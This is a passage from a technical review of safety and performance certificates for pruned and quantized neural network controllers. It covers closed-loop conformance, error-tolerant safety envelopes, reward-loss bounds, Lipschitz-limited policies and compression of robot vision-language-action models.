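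Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, point out that ε-closeness compares two networks on the same input, but in a closed loop the networks receive the same input only at the first step. The paper therefore uses a stronger condition, (L, ε)-conformance, which requires the networks' outputs to differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever their inputs differ by at most δ. A pruning certificate provides ε, and a Lipschitz constant of either network can serve as L.

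For a linear machine s_{t+1} = M s_t + G a_t, they prove that the gap after k steps is at most

‖G‖ ε (h^k − 1)/(h − 1), with h = ‖M‖ + ‖G‖ L.

This is the recursion with the growth factor computed from norms, so it has the weakness described above. The main example is a landing rocket with L = 1, ε = 2 and steps of a thousandth of a second. The growth factor is 1.101, and the bound is 3.2 after 10 steps. After 100 steps it is about 30,000, although the rocket starts at a height of 60. No controller could bring the factor below 1, because ‖M‖ alone is 1.001.

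In a second version, Habeeb and colleagues changed the dynamics so that height and velocity each shrink by 20% per step without any control. The factor is then 0.901, and the bound is 1.3 after 10 steps and never exceeds 2.02. The comparison isolates the effect of h, although no real rocket behaves like this. In both versions the measured gaps were smaller than the bound, by much more when h was above 1.

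To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues join the two networks into one, as Xiang and Shao did, but give each half its own input. The joined network outputs the distance between the two inputs and the distance between the two outputs, and a verification tool searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the condition. The tool usually refuted conformance within seconds, while proofs took longer, and more so as the networks grew. When several pairs (L, ε) were valid for the same two networks, the smallest L gave the tightest bound on the gap.

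The method is meant to reuse an existing safety proof. If the original controller keeps the machine at least a distance α from every unsafe state for k steps, and the gap over those steps stays below α, the new controller is also safe for those k steps. With a growth factor above 1, this works only for short runs.

### Proving safety for every bounded error

An engineer can avoid comparing trajectories by proving that the original controller stays safe under every action error up to a tolerance η, like the one control engineers set for MPC. If the certified bound on the action error from pruning is at most η at every safe state, the pruned controller is also safe.

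Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, prove safety of this kind for unlimited time. They start from a control envelope, which specifies the actions permitted in each state. A proof in a logic for physical systems shows that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the machine in a set of safe states. The remaining task is to check that the network's action, with any error up to η added, is always within the envelope. Each check covers a single step that starts from an arbitrary safe state and ends in a safe state, so errors don't accumulate and no growth factor appears.

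Some envelopes tolerate no error. In their introductory example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a velocity v towards it at least once every T seconds, and any v with Tv ≤ p is safe. If the robot can only move forwards, the only safe choice at the wall is v = 0, and any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the problem, because small forward errors keep bringing the robot closer. If the robot can also reverse, the envelope tolerates velocity errors of up to half the top speed.

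They then examine the controller v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), with T = 1. At the wall, the robot reverses at 0.5. If the sensor overstates the distance by 0.25, the commanded velocity becomes −0.256. A velocity error of 0.25 raises this to −0.006, so the robot still does not approach the wall. They prove that errors of this size are safe at every distance from 0 to 100.

Because the proof allows an error of up to 0.25, the controller can use lower-precision arithmetic, which takes fewer clock cycles. A 32-bit fixed-point version has a rounding error of at most 0.0000054 and takes 68 cycles. A version with at most 17 bits is also safe and takes 30.

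The same method handled four neural networks. Two control the distance to the car ahead, and two advise pilots on how to avoid collisions. The table lists the bits needed when every number in the network has the same width.

| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Building the fixed-point version | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 |
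| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 |

For continuous cruise control, Teuber and colleagues proved a margin of 1.0 in the commanded relative acceleration. They first had to change the envelope, because the earlier version let the car delay braking until only full braking could prevent a crash. Any error that weakened the braking would then have caused a crash.

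The other three networks compute a score for each action and select the action with the highest score. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small error can switch the selection from full braking to full acceleration, so a bound on the final action would be useless. The margin therefore applies to the scores, and the proof shows that switches occur only where both actions are safe. For the cruise controller with three actions, this margin is 0.01. A pruning certificate for such a network must also bound the change in the scores.

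Pruning error and rounding error both count against the margin η. If the certificate is B and the pruned program's rounding error is at most D̂, safety requires B + D̂ ≤ η. In the continuous cruise controller, the rounding analysis needed 31 or 32 bits for every number to guarantee an error below 1.0. Actual rounding errors at that width are probably far smaller, but the tool bounds them with interval methods, which become loose over several dense layers. Also pruning this network would require a wider number format or a tighter rounding analysis.

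### Stability by comparison with a trusted controller

Schwan and colleagues apply the margin approach to networks that imitate MPC. They control a power converter whose single input, the fraction of time a switch is on, lies between 0 and 1. They design a tube MPC, which plans as if there were no errors but keeps a safety distance from every limit. A simple feedback rule holds the actual state within a tube around the plan. This controller keeps current and voltage within their limits as long as each command is off by at most 0.1.

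They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to imitate it and computed a worst-case error of 0.073. This is below the allowed 0.1, so the network respects the same limits and brings the converter close to its target. An engineer who pruned the network afterwards would have to certify that pruning adds an error of at most 0.1 − 0.073 = 0.027, less than 3% of the input's range.

The value of 0.073 comes from a mixed-integer program that contains both controllers. Each ReLU unit needs one on/off variable. The MPC's action solves an optimisation problem, and at the optimum each limit is either active or has no influence on the solution, so each limit also needs one on/off variable. The solver searches for the state where the two actions differ most. If the original network replaced the MPC, the same program would compute the exact maximum action deviation of a pruned ReLU controller.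 However, solving times grew exponentially with the number of units, from seconds to hours for networks with up to six hidden layers of 100 units.

A network can also be stable when its error exceeds any available margin. To prove this, Schwan and colleagues use J*(s), the lowest total cost that the MPC can plan from state s. If J* falls at every step, the machine approaches its target. Their direct test requires that

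J*(next state) ≤ J*(s) − c‖s‖²,

where c is a small positive constant and the target is at zero. Their other test fixes the network's action as the first move and lets the MPC plan the rest. The resulting plan may cost more than J*(s), but the excess must be smaller than the cost of the first step by at least c‖s‖². Once the machine has taken that step, the remaining plan costs less than J*(s), so J* has fallen. A mixed-integer quadratic program finds the state that comes closest to violating each test.

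A second network for the converter passed both tests although its worst-case error was 0.24, which occurred at 6.79 volts, near the limit of 7. Using a single number for the whole region means assuming that an error this large could occur at every state, while the tests check whether each error does any harm at the state where it occurs.

However, the direct test skips every state from which the network's action leads somewhere the MPC has no valid plan. A machine that starts in a tested state can still reach a skipped one, although the accompanying theorem states that it cannot. Consider a machine with s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, a state (p, q) and the limit p ≥ −0.1, and let J* be proportional to ‖s‖². Suppose the controller moves (p, q) to (0.5p − 0.1|q|, 0.5q). This shortens the state by more than 40% at every step, so all the tested states pass. From the tested state (1, 4), the machine moves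 to (0.1, 2), which the test skips because the next move leads to (−0.15, 1) and violates the limit.

The result does hold on any set of the form J*(s) ≤ constant that contains no skipped states, because the machine stays inside the set as J* falls. The stability region that Schwan and colleagues plot for the converter is an outer approximation, not such a set. It rules out the states outside it but guarantees nothing about those inside.

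They also compare their tests with Fabiani and Goulart's thresholds, which use only the worst-case error and its Lipschitz constant. The example is a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line by a force between −1 and 1. An error below 0.1673 guarantees that the mass ends up near the target. To guarantee that it converges to the target itself, the error must be below 0.0010 and its Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. The larger networks met the first threshold, but none had an error below 0.0010, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too high. The direct test succeeded even for some very small networks that failed the first threshold. To guarantee convergence through these thresholds, a pruning certificate would have to bound the error below 0.0010, which is a two-thousandth of the vacuous level.

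### Deviation from a reference loop

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares a network's closed loop with that of a trusted linear controller. As in the trajectory recursion, it splits the difference between the two commands into the difference between the controllers at the same state and the network's response to the gap between the two states. For the second part it uses the network's actual slopes instead of a norm, so the analysis can account for feedback reducing the gap. The analysis can also include delays and nonlinear effects in the machine.

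The result is a number γ such that

‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ γ √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²),

where y and ŷ are the outputs of the two loops, d is the command signal and x̂ is the state of the reference loop. Here ‖·‖ measures a signal over the whole run, by integrating its square over time and taking the square root.

γ was 0.040 for a one-joint robot arm controlled by a network with 13 hidden units. This analysis assumes that the joint angle stays within 90 degrees of zero, which would need its own proof. For a simulated Mars lander controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 units, γ was 0.099 to 0.199 for the three position coordinates and 0.012 to 0.024 for the velocities.

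Zenati and Aouf then use γ to draw a band around the reference trajectory and state that the machine never leaves it. This is wrong because a bound on a signal's total size over a run does not limit its size at each instant. An error of 1 radian that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second has a total size of only 0.01. Their second theorem does bound the largest error at any instant, so a band based on it would be valid, but the band they draw for the arm uses γ.

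Even a valid band may be too wide for the task. In 100 simulated landings that started more than 8 km from the target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, the landing errors reached 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second. One trajectory presented as staying within the expected region is labeled "failed landing".

A pruning certificate could replace the first part of their split if the trusted controller were the original network. But their method needs a linear reference, so for most neural controllers the method would bound the distance to a linear approximation of the original loop.

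### Lost reward

In reinforcement learning, the measure of a controller is its total reward, and Shamrai bounds how much pruning can reduce it. The bound applies to a policy that chooses at random among A actions. The network scores each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and R_max, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ < 1 (unrelated to the γ above). The total is then at most R_max/(1 − γ).

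The certificate limits the change in the scores to C_max ‖δW‖. Softmax does not increase distances, so the two policies' probability vectors are at most this far apart. The sum of the absolute differences between their A entries is at most √A times the Euclidean distance between the vectors. The total variation is half of that sum, so it is at most √A C_max ‖δW‖/2. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of actions.

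A wrong choice can cost at most all future reward, R_max/(1 − γ), so choosing with the wrong probabilities at one step costs at most the total variation times this amount. The pruned policy can do this at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The lost reward is therefore at most

R_max √A C_max ‖δW‖ / (2(1 − γ)²).

Shamrai's bound is proportional to the same expression. It is informative only if it is below R_max/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could lose. Up to a constant factor, this means √A C_max ‖δW‖ must be below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for the common choice γ = 0.99. If pruning changes several layers, the repaired certificate must replace C_max ‖δW‖.

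The factor √A is avoidable. When the scores change by a vector v, the total variation is at most a quarter of the difference between the largest and smallest entries of v, and that difference is at most √2 ‖v‖. The total variation is therefore at most about 0.35 C_max ‖δW‖ for any number of actions. With 18 actions, this makes the bound on lost reward six times smaller, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is informative for any certificate below 0.028.

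The square of 1 − γ is harder to remove, because some machines lose nearly that much reward. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99, a perfect policy earns 100. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 at each step earns about 91, so the actual loss is about 9, close to the bound of 0.001/(1 − 0.99)² = 10.

The bound is far too pessimistic for most machines, because they recover from small errors. It also fails for controllers that output a single command instead of probabilities, because the total variation distance between two such controllers is 1 wherever their commands differ, even by a millionth of a newton.

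For a contracting closed loop, the trajectory gap gives a better bound. In the example at the start of this section, a certificate of 0.05 kept the two states within 0.05 of each other. If the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most 1 per unit of state, pruning lowers the reward by at most 0.05 per step. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the total loss is at most 5 out of a possible 100. For a policy that samples its actions, a certificate of the same size on its scores gives a total-variation bound of about 177, even without the factor √A, which is vacuous because it exceeds 100.

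## When is a loose certificate still useful?

A certificate that is a hundred times too large can still show that a change to the weights is harmless if the change is small enough. Rounding the weights to eight bits can be small enough in a shallow controller, but deleting half of them rarely is. A loose certificate might also help an engineer choose which layer to prune, because that choice only requires ranking the layers correctly.

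### Rounding changes the weights far less than pruning

Trained weights often have a roughly Gaussian distribution, which makes the size of a change easy to calculate. Take weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Magnitude pruning deletes every weight between −t and t, so the mean squared change is

p − 2tφ(t),

where p is the share of weights deleted and φ is the standard normal density. Deleting half of the weights requires t = 0.674, which gives 0.071, and the square root of that is 0.27. Rounding to a grid with spacing q gives a root-mean-square error of q/√12. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so over a range of ±4 standard deviations the spacing is 0.031 and the error is about 0.009.

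For a large matrix of independent weights, these numbers are also the relative changes ρ = ‖δW‖/‖W‖ used in the certificate. The table applies the repaired certificate to the square random ReLU networks from the section on looseness, with the same change in every layer. It gives the certificate as a multiple of the length of a typical action. If a typical action is half as long as the longest allowed one, a value of 4 or more is vacuous.

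| Change in every layer | ρ | 2 layers | 3 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% deleted | 0.8% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 18 |
| Eight-bit rounding | 0.9% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 20 |
| 20% deleted | 6.5% | 0.74 | 3.1 | 140 |
| Four-bit rounding | 11% | 1.3 | 5.3 | 240 |
| 50% deleted | 27% | 3.0 | 12 | 530 |
| 75% deleted | 53% | 5.5 | 22 | 790 |
| 90% deleted | 75% | 7.0 | 25 | 740 |

The certificate for eight-bit rounding is well below the vacuous level in networks with two or three layers, but none of the certificates is informative at six layers. For heavy pruning in deep networks, the values are too large to be plausible estimates of harm. The certificate for deleting half the weights is 530 typical lengths, but deleting every weight would make the action zero, and the same norms limit that deviation to 362 typical lengths.

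The table assumes that no state is longer than a typical one. If the software instead clips each measurement at ten standard deviations, every entry grows tenfold. Only three entries then stay below 4: 5% pruning with two layers, 5% pruning with three layers, and eight-bit rounding with two layers.

The comparison also favours rounding when both methods save the same memory. Starting from 16-bit weights, eight-bit rounding and 50% pruning each halve the storage, ignoring the memory needed to record where the zeros are, but pruning changes the weights 30 times as much. *Pruning vs Quantization* (Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) compared four-bit rounding with 75% pruning in the same way and found signal-to-noise ratios of 19.1 and 5.6 decibels, which correspond to the 11% and 53% in the table.

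Outliers weaken quantization's advantage over pruning because the quantization grid must cover them. If one weight stretches the range from ±4 to ±40 standard deviations, the eight-bit error rises to 9%, while the pruning error hardly changes. Even so, when Kuzmin and colleagues compared the two methods on the weights of 46 image models and three language models, pruning gave the smaller error only at very high compression, around two or three bits per weight, and mainly in layers with many outliers.

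### The price of looseness

Shamrai proposes using the bound to find the largest admissible amount of pruning before deployment, and leaves pruning schedules that respect this limit to future work. In the three-layer cart controller, the second layer had a norm of 3 and a budget of 0.0077, a relative change of 0.26%. In a wide Gaussian layer, a change of that size would permit deleting about 2.3% of the weights.

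If the certificate is ten times too large, the true budget is 2.6% and would permit deleting 11% of the weights, or 49% if the certificate is a hundred times too large. The permitted share changes less than the budget does because pruning removes the smallest weights first. For light pruning, the share grows as the budget to the power of two thirds. But pruning only the 2.3% that the certificate permits saves almost nothing, so the sparsity lost to looseness still determines whether pruning is worthwhile.

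Looseness is less of a problem for rounding. Each extra bit halves the error, so a certificate that is ten times too large requires 3.3 extra bits per weight, and one that is a hundred times too large requires 6.6. For the cart's second layer, eight-bit rounding would exceed the budget, but 11 bits would be enough. The fixed-point controllers that Teuber and colleagues proved safe also use extra bits to get a guarantee.

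### Policies with a small Lipschitz constant by design

An engineer can also reduce the certificate by training the original network differently. Without biases, the certificate for one changed layer is

B = K R ρ,

where K is the product of all the layers' norms and R limits the length of the state. Halving K during training halves the certificate for every later change.

How much performance a Lipschitz limit sacrifices depends on how training enforces it. Barbara and colleagues trained networks to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. An unconstrained policy scored −153 on average, and one with a limit of 4 scored −157, where 0 would be perfect. The unconstrained policy switched abruptly between full torque in opposite directions. When measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, it could no longer hold the pendulum up, but the limited policy could. A limit of 3 was too strict and made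 control worse.

Their results for the video game Pong show how much layer design matters. An unconstrained network averaged 20.1, where the best possible score is 21.

| Certified limit | Spectral normalisation | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

With K limited to 20, the Cayley design lost almost no performance. The search described earlier found a slope of 738 in the unconstrained network, so that network's K must be at least 738, about 37 times the limit.

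Pruning cancels part of this gain. For entries of the same average size, an orthogonal matrix has half the spectral norm of a Gaussian one, but the weight change from pruning behaves like a random matrix in both cases, so ρ is about twice as large for an orthogonal layer. For a controller with orthogonal layers, K = 4 and R = 2, rounding one layer to eight bits gives a certificate of about 0.14, while deleting half of that layer's weights gives 4.3, which is vacuous for a single motor.

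The Sandwich design treats each activation and the matrices around it as one unit and limits their combined effect with LipSDP-like conditions. Individual matrices can then have norms above 1, which explains why policies built this way play better under strict limits. The product of those norms can also exceed the certified limit, so a pruning certificate needs a LipSDP-type bound for the parts of the network before and after the changed layer.

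Engineers already train policies with limited Lipschitz constants for reasons other than pruning. Earlier work on humanoid robots used the limit mainly to damp oscillations, according to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies such a limit to policies that imitate an expert, and uses it to bound the reward lost when an adversary alters the observations. Policies trained this way would get smaller pruning certificates without extra work.

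### Comparing layers

K and R are the same for every layer, so ranking layers by their certificates gives the same order as ranking them by their relative changes ρ. This order stays the same even if K is off by a factor of a million.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, built a pruning rule called LAMP on this observation. They start from the worst-case change in the output over all inputs of length at most 1, and bound it by the same product with Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. Each weight w then gets the score

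w² / (sum of the squares of w and all larger weights in its layer),

and the rule deletes the weights with the lowest scores in the whole network. Because smaller weights go first, the denominator is the squared norm of what remains of the layer. The rule therefore uses the norms of the partly pruned network, as the repaired certificate does.

Suppose one layer has weights 3, 2 and 1, and another has weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting the three smallest weights overall would empty the second layer and disconnect the network's input from its output. LAMP gives the weights in both layers scores of 1, 4/13 and 1/14, so it first removes the smallest weight from each. It also always keeps at least one weight per layer, since the largest has a score of 1.

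Lee and colleagues tested LAMP on image classifiers, where it gave better accuracy than the other allocation rules at equal sparsity. With 1.44% of EfficientNet-B0's weights left, LAMP reached 88.1% accuracy. The strongest alternative, the Erdős–Rényi kernel rule, which sets each layer's sparsity from its dimensions, reached 77.8%. LAMP also kept the first and last layers fairly dense, as experienced engineers do by hand. In another classifier pruned to 3.52% of its weights, LAMP kept 79% of the weights in the first layer and 62% in the last.

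This supports the rule but doesn't directly support the certificate's order, because the networks were retrained between pruning steps and the tests measured accuracy. Lee and colleagues call the link between worst-case distortion and accuracy after retraining speculation. Later results are mixed. *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026) repaired pruned networks without labelled data. At 90% sparsity on images from 100 categories, LAMP beat the Erdős–Rényi rule 40.1% to 38.1% on an 18-layer network but lost 59.8% to 61.4% on a 34-layer one.

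Certificates can also put options in the wrong order when some are looser than others. In the earlier network with 17 inputs and 256 hidden units, deleting one weight of 0.1 gives a certificate of 6.6, but the true maximum deviation is 0.1. Reducing all 4,352 first-layer weights by 0.001, as rounding downwards might, gives a certificate of 4.35, which is also the true maximum. Judged by the certificates, the second change looks safer, although its true maximum deviation is 43 times as large.

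For large language models, several rules for choosing how much to prune each layer are based on how errors propagate between layers. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that a larger error in one layer raises a lower bound on the error in the next, which is a reason to prune early layers less. *SPARE* (2026) weights each layer's error by a product of Lipschitz factors for later layers, but uses this formula only to motivate its method and does not estimate the product.

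Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, measured how such errors propagate. They added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer language model, and tracked the relative error through the layers after it. With 1% noise, about the size of a pruning error, the relative error usually grew if it started in an early layer and shrank if it started in a middle or late one, though neighbouring layers sometimes differed substantially. With 0.01% noise, it grew with depth wherever it started.

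A Lipschitz constant must cover small and large errors with the same factor, so it misses the shrinking that occurs at the size of a real pruning error. When Jing and colleagues adjusted two existing allocation rules by the measured ratios, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 7.13% at 70% sparsity. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues compared a certificate's ranking of layers with the ranking by measured output change. For a small controller, an engineer can make that comparison in minutes by pruning one layer at a time and running the original and pruned networks on recorded states. If the rankings disagree, the measurements are the better guide to which layer to prune, and only the final network needs a certificate.

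### A bound that falls with every deleted weight

A Lipschitz product also appears in the bound that Pedley and colleagues give for attacks on a policy's observations. An attack that alters the observations by up to ε costs at most

α c L̃ ε

in total reward. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For each layer, it takes the smaller of two quantities: the Frobenius norm, and the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum of absolute values. Neither can rise when a weight becomes zero, although the true sensitivity can, as the earlier 2 × 2 matrix showed.

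The other two factors make the bound very large. With discount factor γ and rewards between −R_max and R_max,

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max.

For γ = 0.99, which Pedley and colleagues use, this is 19,802 R_max. Their policies add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to each action, and for such policies c = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 3.99. The bound is therefore about 79,000 L̃ε R_max. Total reward always lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no attack can cost more than 200 R_max. The bound is informative only if

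L̃ε < 200/79,000 ≈ 0.0025.

On the simulated walking robot Walker2d, the attacks change each of 17 measurements by up to 0.05, so the total change has a Euclidean length of up to 0.21. L̃ would have to be below 0.012. Trained robot policies usually have far larger Lipschitz constants. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) measured constants from 0.2 to 15 on three manipulation tasks, and L̃ is larger still because it is an upper bound. For a 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the smaller of the two substitutes for that norm is about 14.

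Pruning cannot close this gap. Even if L̃ started at 1, it would have to fall by a factor of 80, but deleting 90% of the weights in three Gaussian layers reduces the product of their Frobenius norms by a factor of only 3.4. The theorem is correct that pruning lowers the bound for these Gaussian policies, but the bound remains vacuous.

The same threshold applies to the term for reward lost through pruning itself. That term is α times c times a bound on the average action deviation, so it is informative only if pruning changes the action by less than 0.0025 on average.

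For policies that choose among a list of actions, the theorem's constant is also too small. Pedley and colleagues set c = 1/4, but with two actions, changing the scores from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1) raises the first action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5498. This change of 0.0498 exceeds the claimed limit of 0.0354. The correct constant is √2/4, or about 0.35. The experiments all use Gaussian policies, so this error does not affect them.

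### What the pruning experiments found

Pedley and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to control three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They pruned the networks gradually during training and averaged the results over five random seeds. They tested four attacks. One alters the observations at random, and another searches for observations that the policy's own value estimate rates as worst. MAD searches for the largest change in the policy's choice of action, and Robust Sarsa trains a separate value estimate to find the most harmful action it can provoke.

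For each pruning method, the table lists the sparsity with the best average of normal reward and reward under attack. All scores are relative to an unpruned network with the same adversarial training, so 1 means no change. "Straight-through" is a variant of magnitude pruning that keeps updating deleted weights in case they become useful again. Saliency pruning estimates each weight's effect on the training loss.

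| Robot | Method | Best sparsity | No attack | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | Straight-through | 90% | 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| Hopper | Saliency | 85% | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | Straight-through | 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
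| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d | Saliency | 30% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | Straight-through | 50% | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | Saliency | 85% | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

On average, pruned policies did better under attack than unpruned ones in 11 of the 12 cases. For the worst seeds, scores relative to the unpruned policy were below 1 in seven cases and above 1 in only three. Magnitude pruning on Walker2d averaged 1.24, but its worst seed scored 0.53. Extreme pruning does not explain that low score, because the worst-seed scores use the best sparsity for each attack, which for that policy was most often 30%. It is unclear whether the unpruned score is also from a worst seed. If it is an average, some of the shortfall would occur without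 any pruning.

Several statements in the paper's text don't match these numbers. The text places the best sparsity at 30 to 50% for Hopper and Walker2d and at 50 to 70% for HalfCheetah, but half of the 12 values are 85% or 90%. It describes Walker2d as collapsing beyond 50%, but two methods did best on Walker2d at 70%. It reports gains of 1.1 to 1.6 times, but the averages range from 0.90 to 1.37. The worst-seed scores don't support its claim that the gains persist across training runs. Random pruning, which the text calls the least reliable method, had the best worst seed on two of the three robots.

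Selecting the best sparsity also inflates the scores, because the best of many noisy results would tend to exceed 1 even if pruning had no effect. The experiments measure reward under four attacks, and a stronger attack could do more damage, so the gains are not higher certified robustness, although Pedley and colleagues describe them that way. The results suggest that moderate pruning often makes these policies less fragile, but they do not make the theorem's bound a usable guarantee.

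### Large robot policies

Many general-purpose robots now use vision-language-action models, networks with billions of weights that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The certificate does not apply directly to these models because they contain attention layers. Attention takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between tokens, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant.

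Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 0, c and −c, and the first token weights each token x_j in proportion to exp(x₁x_j). At x₁ = 0, all three weights are equal and the first output is 0. Raising x₁ slightly shifts weight from −c to c, and the output rises at a rate of (2c² + 1)/3. That rate is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

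A finite bound exists if the inputs stay within a limited range, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that they always do in practice. But such bounds grow with the length of the tokens and, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, with the number of tokens.

Designing for a small constant also reduces accuracy much more in language models than it reduced performance in Pong. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention so that it has a finite constant and trained language models with 145 million parameters. With a limit of 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. A version that matched the ordinary model had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Even for an input change of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, this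 bound guarantees only that the output changes by at most 10²⁴⁸. Yet no activation in that model exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so it operated far from the worst case.

Researchers therefore judge compressed robot policies mainly by running them. In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed whole channels from the language part of the π0.5 model, retrained the model on examples, and then improved it further by reinforcement learning in simulation. The table gives average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated manipulation tasks.

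| Parameters in the language part | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.34 billion (unpruned) | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.74 billion | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.41 billion | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.26 billion | 90.7% | 95.5% |
| 0.09 billion | 84.6% | 93.5% |

Pruning removed 96% of the smallest version's language part. Its success rate fell more on the longest tasks than on average, from 92.2% to 75.0%, and recovered only to 84.6% after retraining. A certificate on the weight change would have no role in this process because retraining deliberately changes the remaining weights.

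Pruning can severely reduce performance without enough repair. In *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), pruning cut the average success rate on LIBERO to 3.6%, and the paper's recovery method raised it to 40.4%.

Pruning can also do damage that success rates don't reflect. In *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest 5 to 20% of the weights in three models without retraining. Average success on LIBERO fell by at most 2.7 percentage points, but in the worst case the robot's hand travelled a 5.6% longer path and its jerk, a measure of abrupt motion, rose by 11%. On the harder Bridge benchmark, deleting 5% of one model's weights lengthened the path by 46.2% but lowered success by only 0.2%. On one LIBERO task, a model took 13 seconds with 5% of its weights deleted and 21 seconds with 20% deleted, yet it succeeded in all 50 runs at each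 level. Fifty successes in 50 independent runs show only that the failure rate is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

These measurements also allow a rough check of whether the size of the weight change predicts harm. For Gaussian weights, four-bit rounding changes a layer by about 11% and deleting a tenth of the weights changes it by about 2.3%, so rounding would be nearly five times worse by a certificate's measure. In one of the models, π0, which method did more harm depended on the kind of harm. Rounding raised jerk by 19.5%, compared with 11% for deletion, but it lengthened the hand's path by only 1.1%, compared with 5.6%, and reduced success less.

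*QVLA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the action deviation itself. The method rounds or deletes one channel at a time, estimates how far the robot's actions move on sample data, and gives more bits to the channels with the largest effect. Compressing the parts that translate the model's internal signals into actions did far more harm than compressing the part that processes images. The formula K R ρ would assign the same harm to equal relative changes in these parts. With the measured ranking, the compressed model needed 29.2% of the original memory and kept 98.9% of the performance.

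In *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a tolerance on the action and train a small network to predict how much each piece of the image representation can change before the action deviates by more than that tolerance. They first compress the pieces that are predicted to allow the most change. The predictions rank the pieces but don't guarantee that the action stays within tolerance, because the network can overestimate the allowable change on images unlike its training data.
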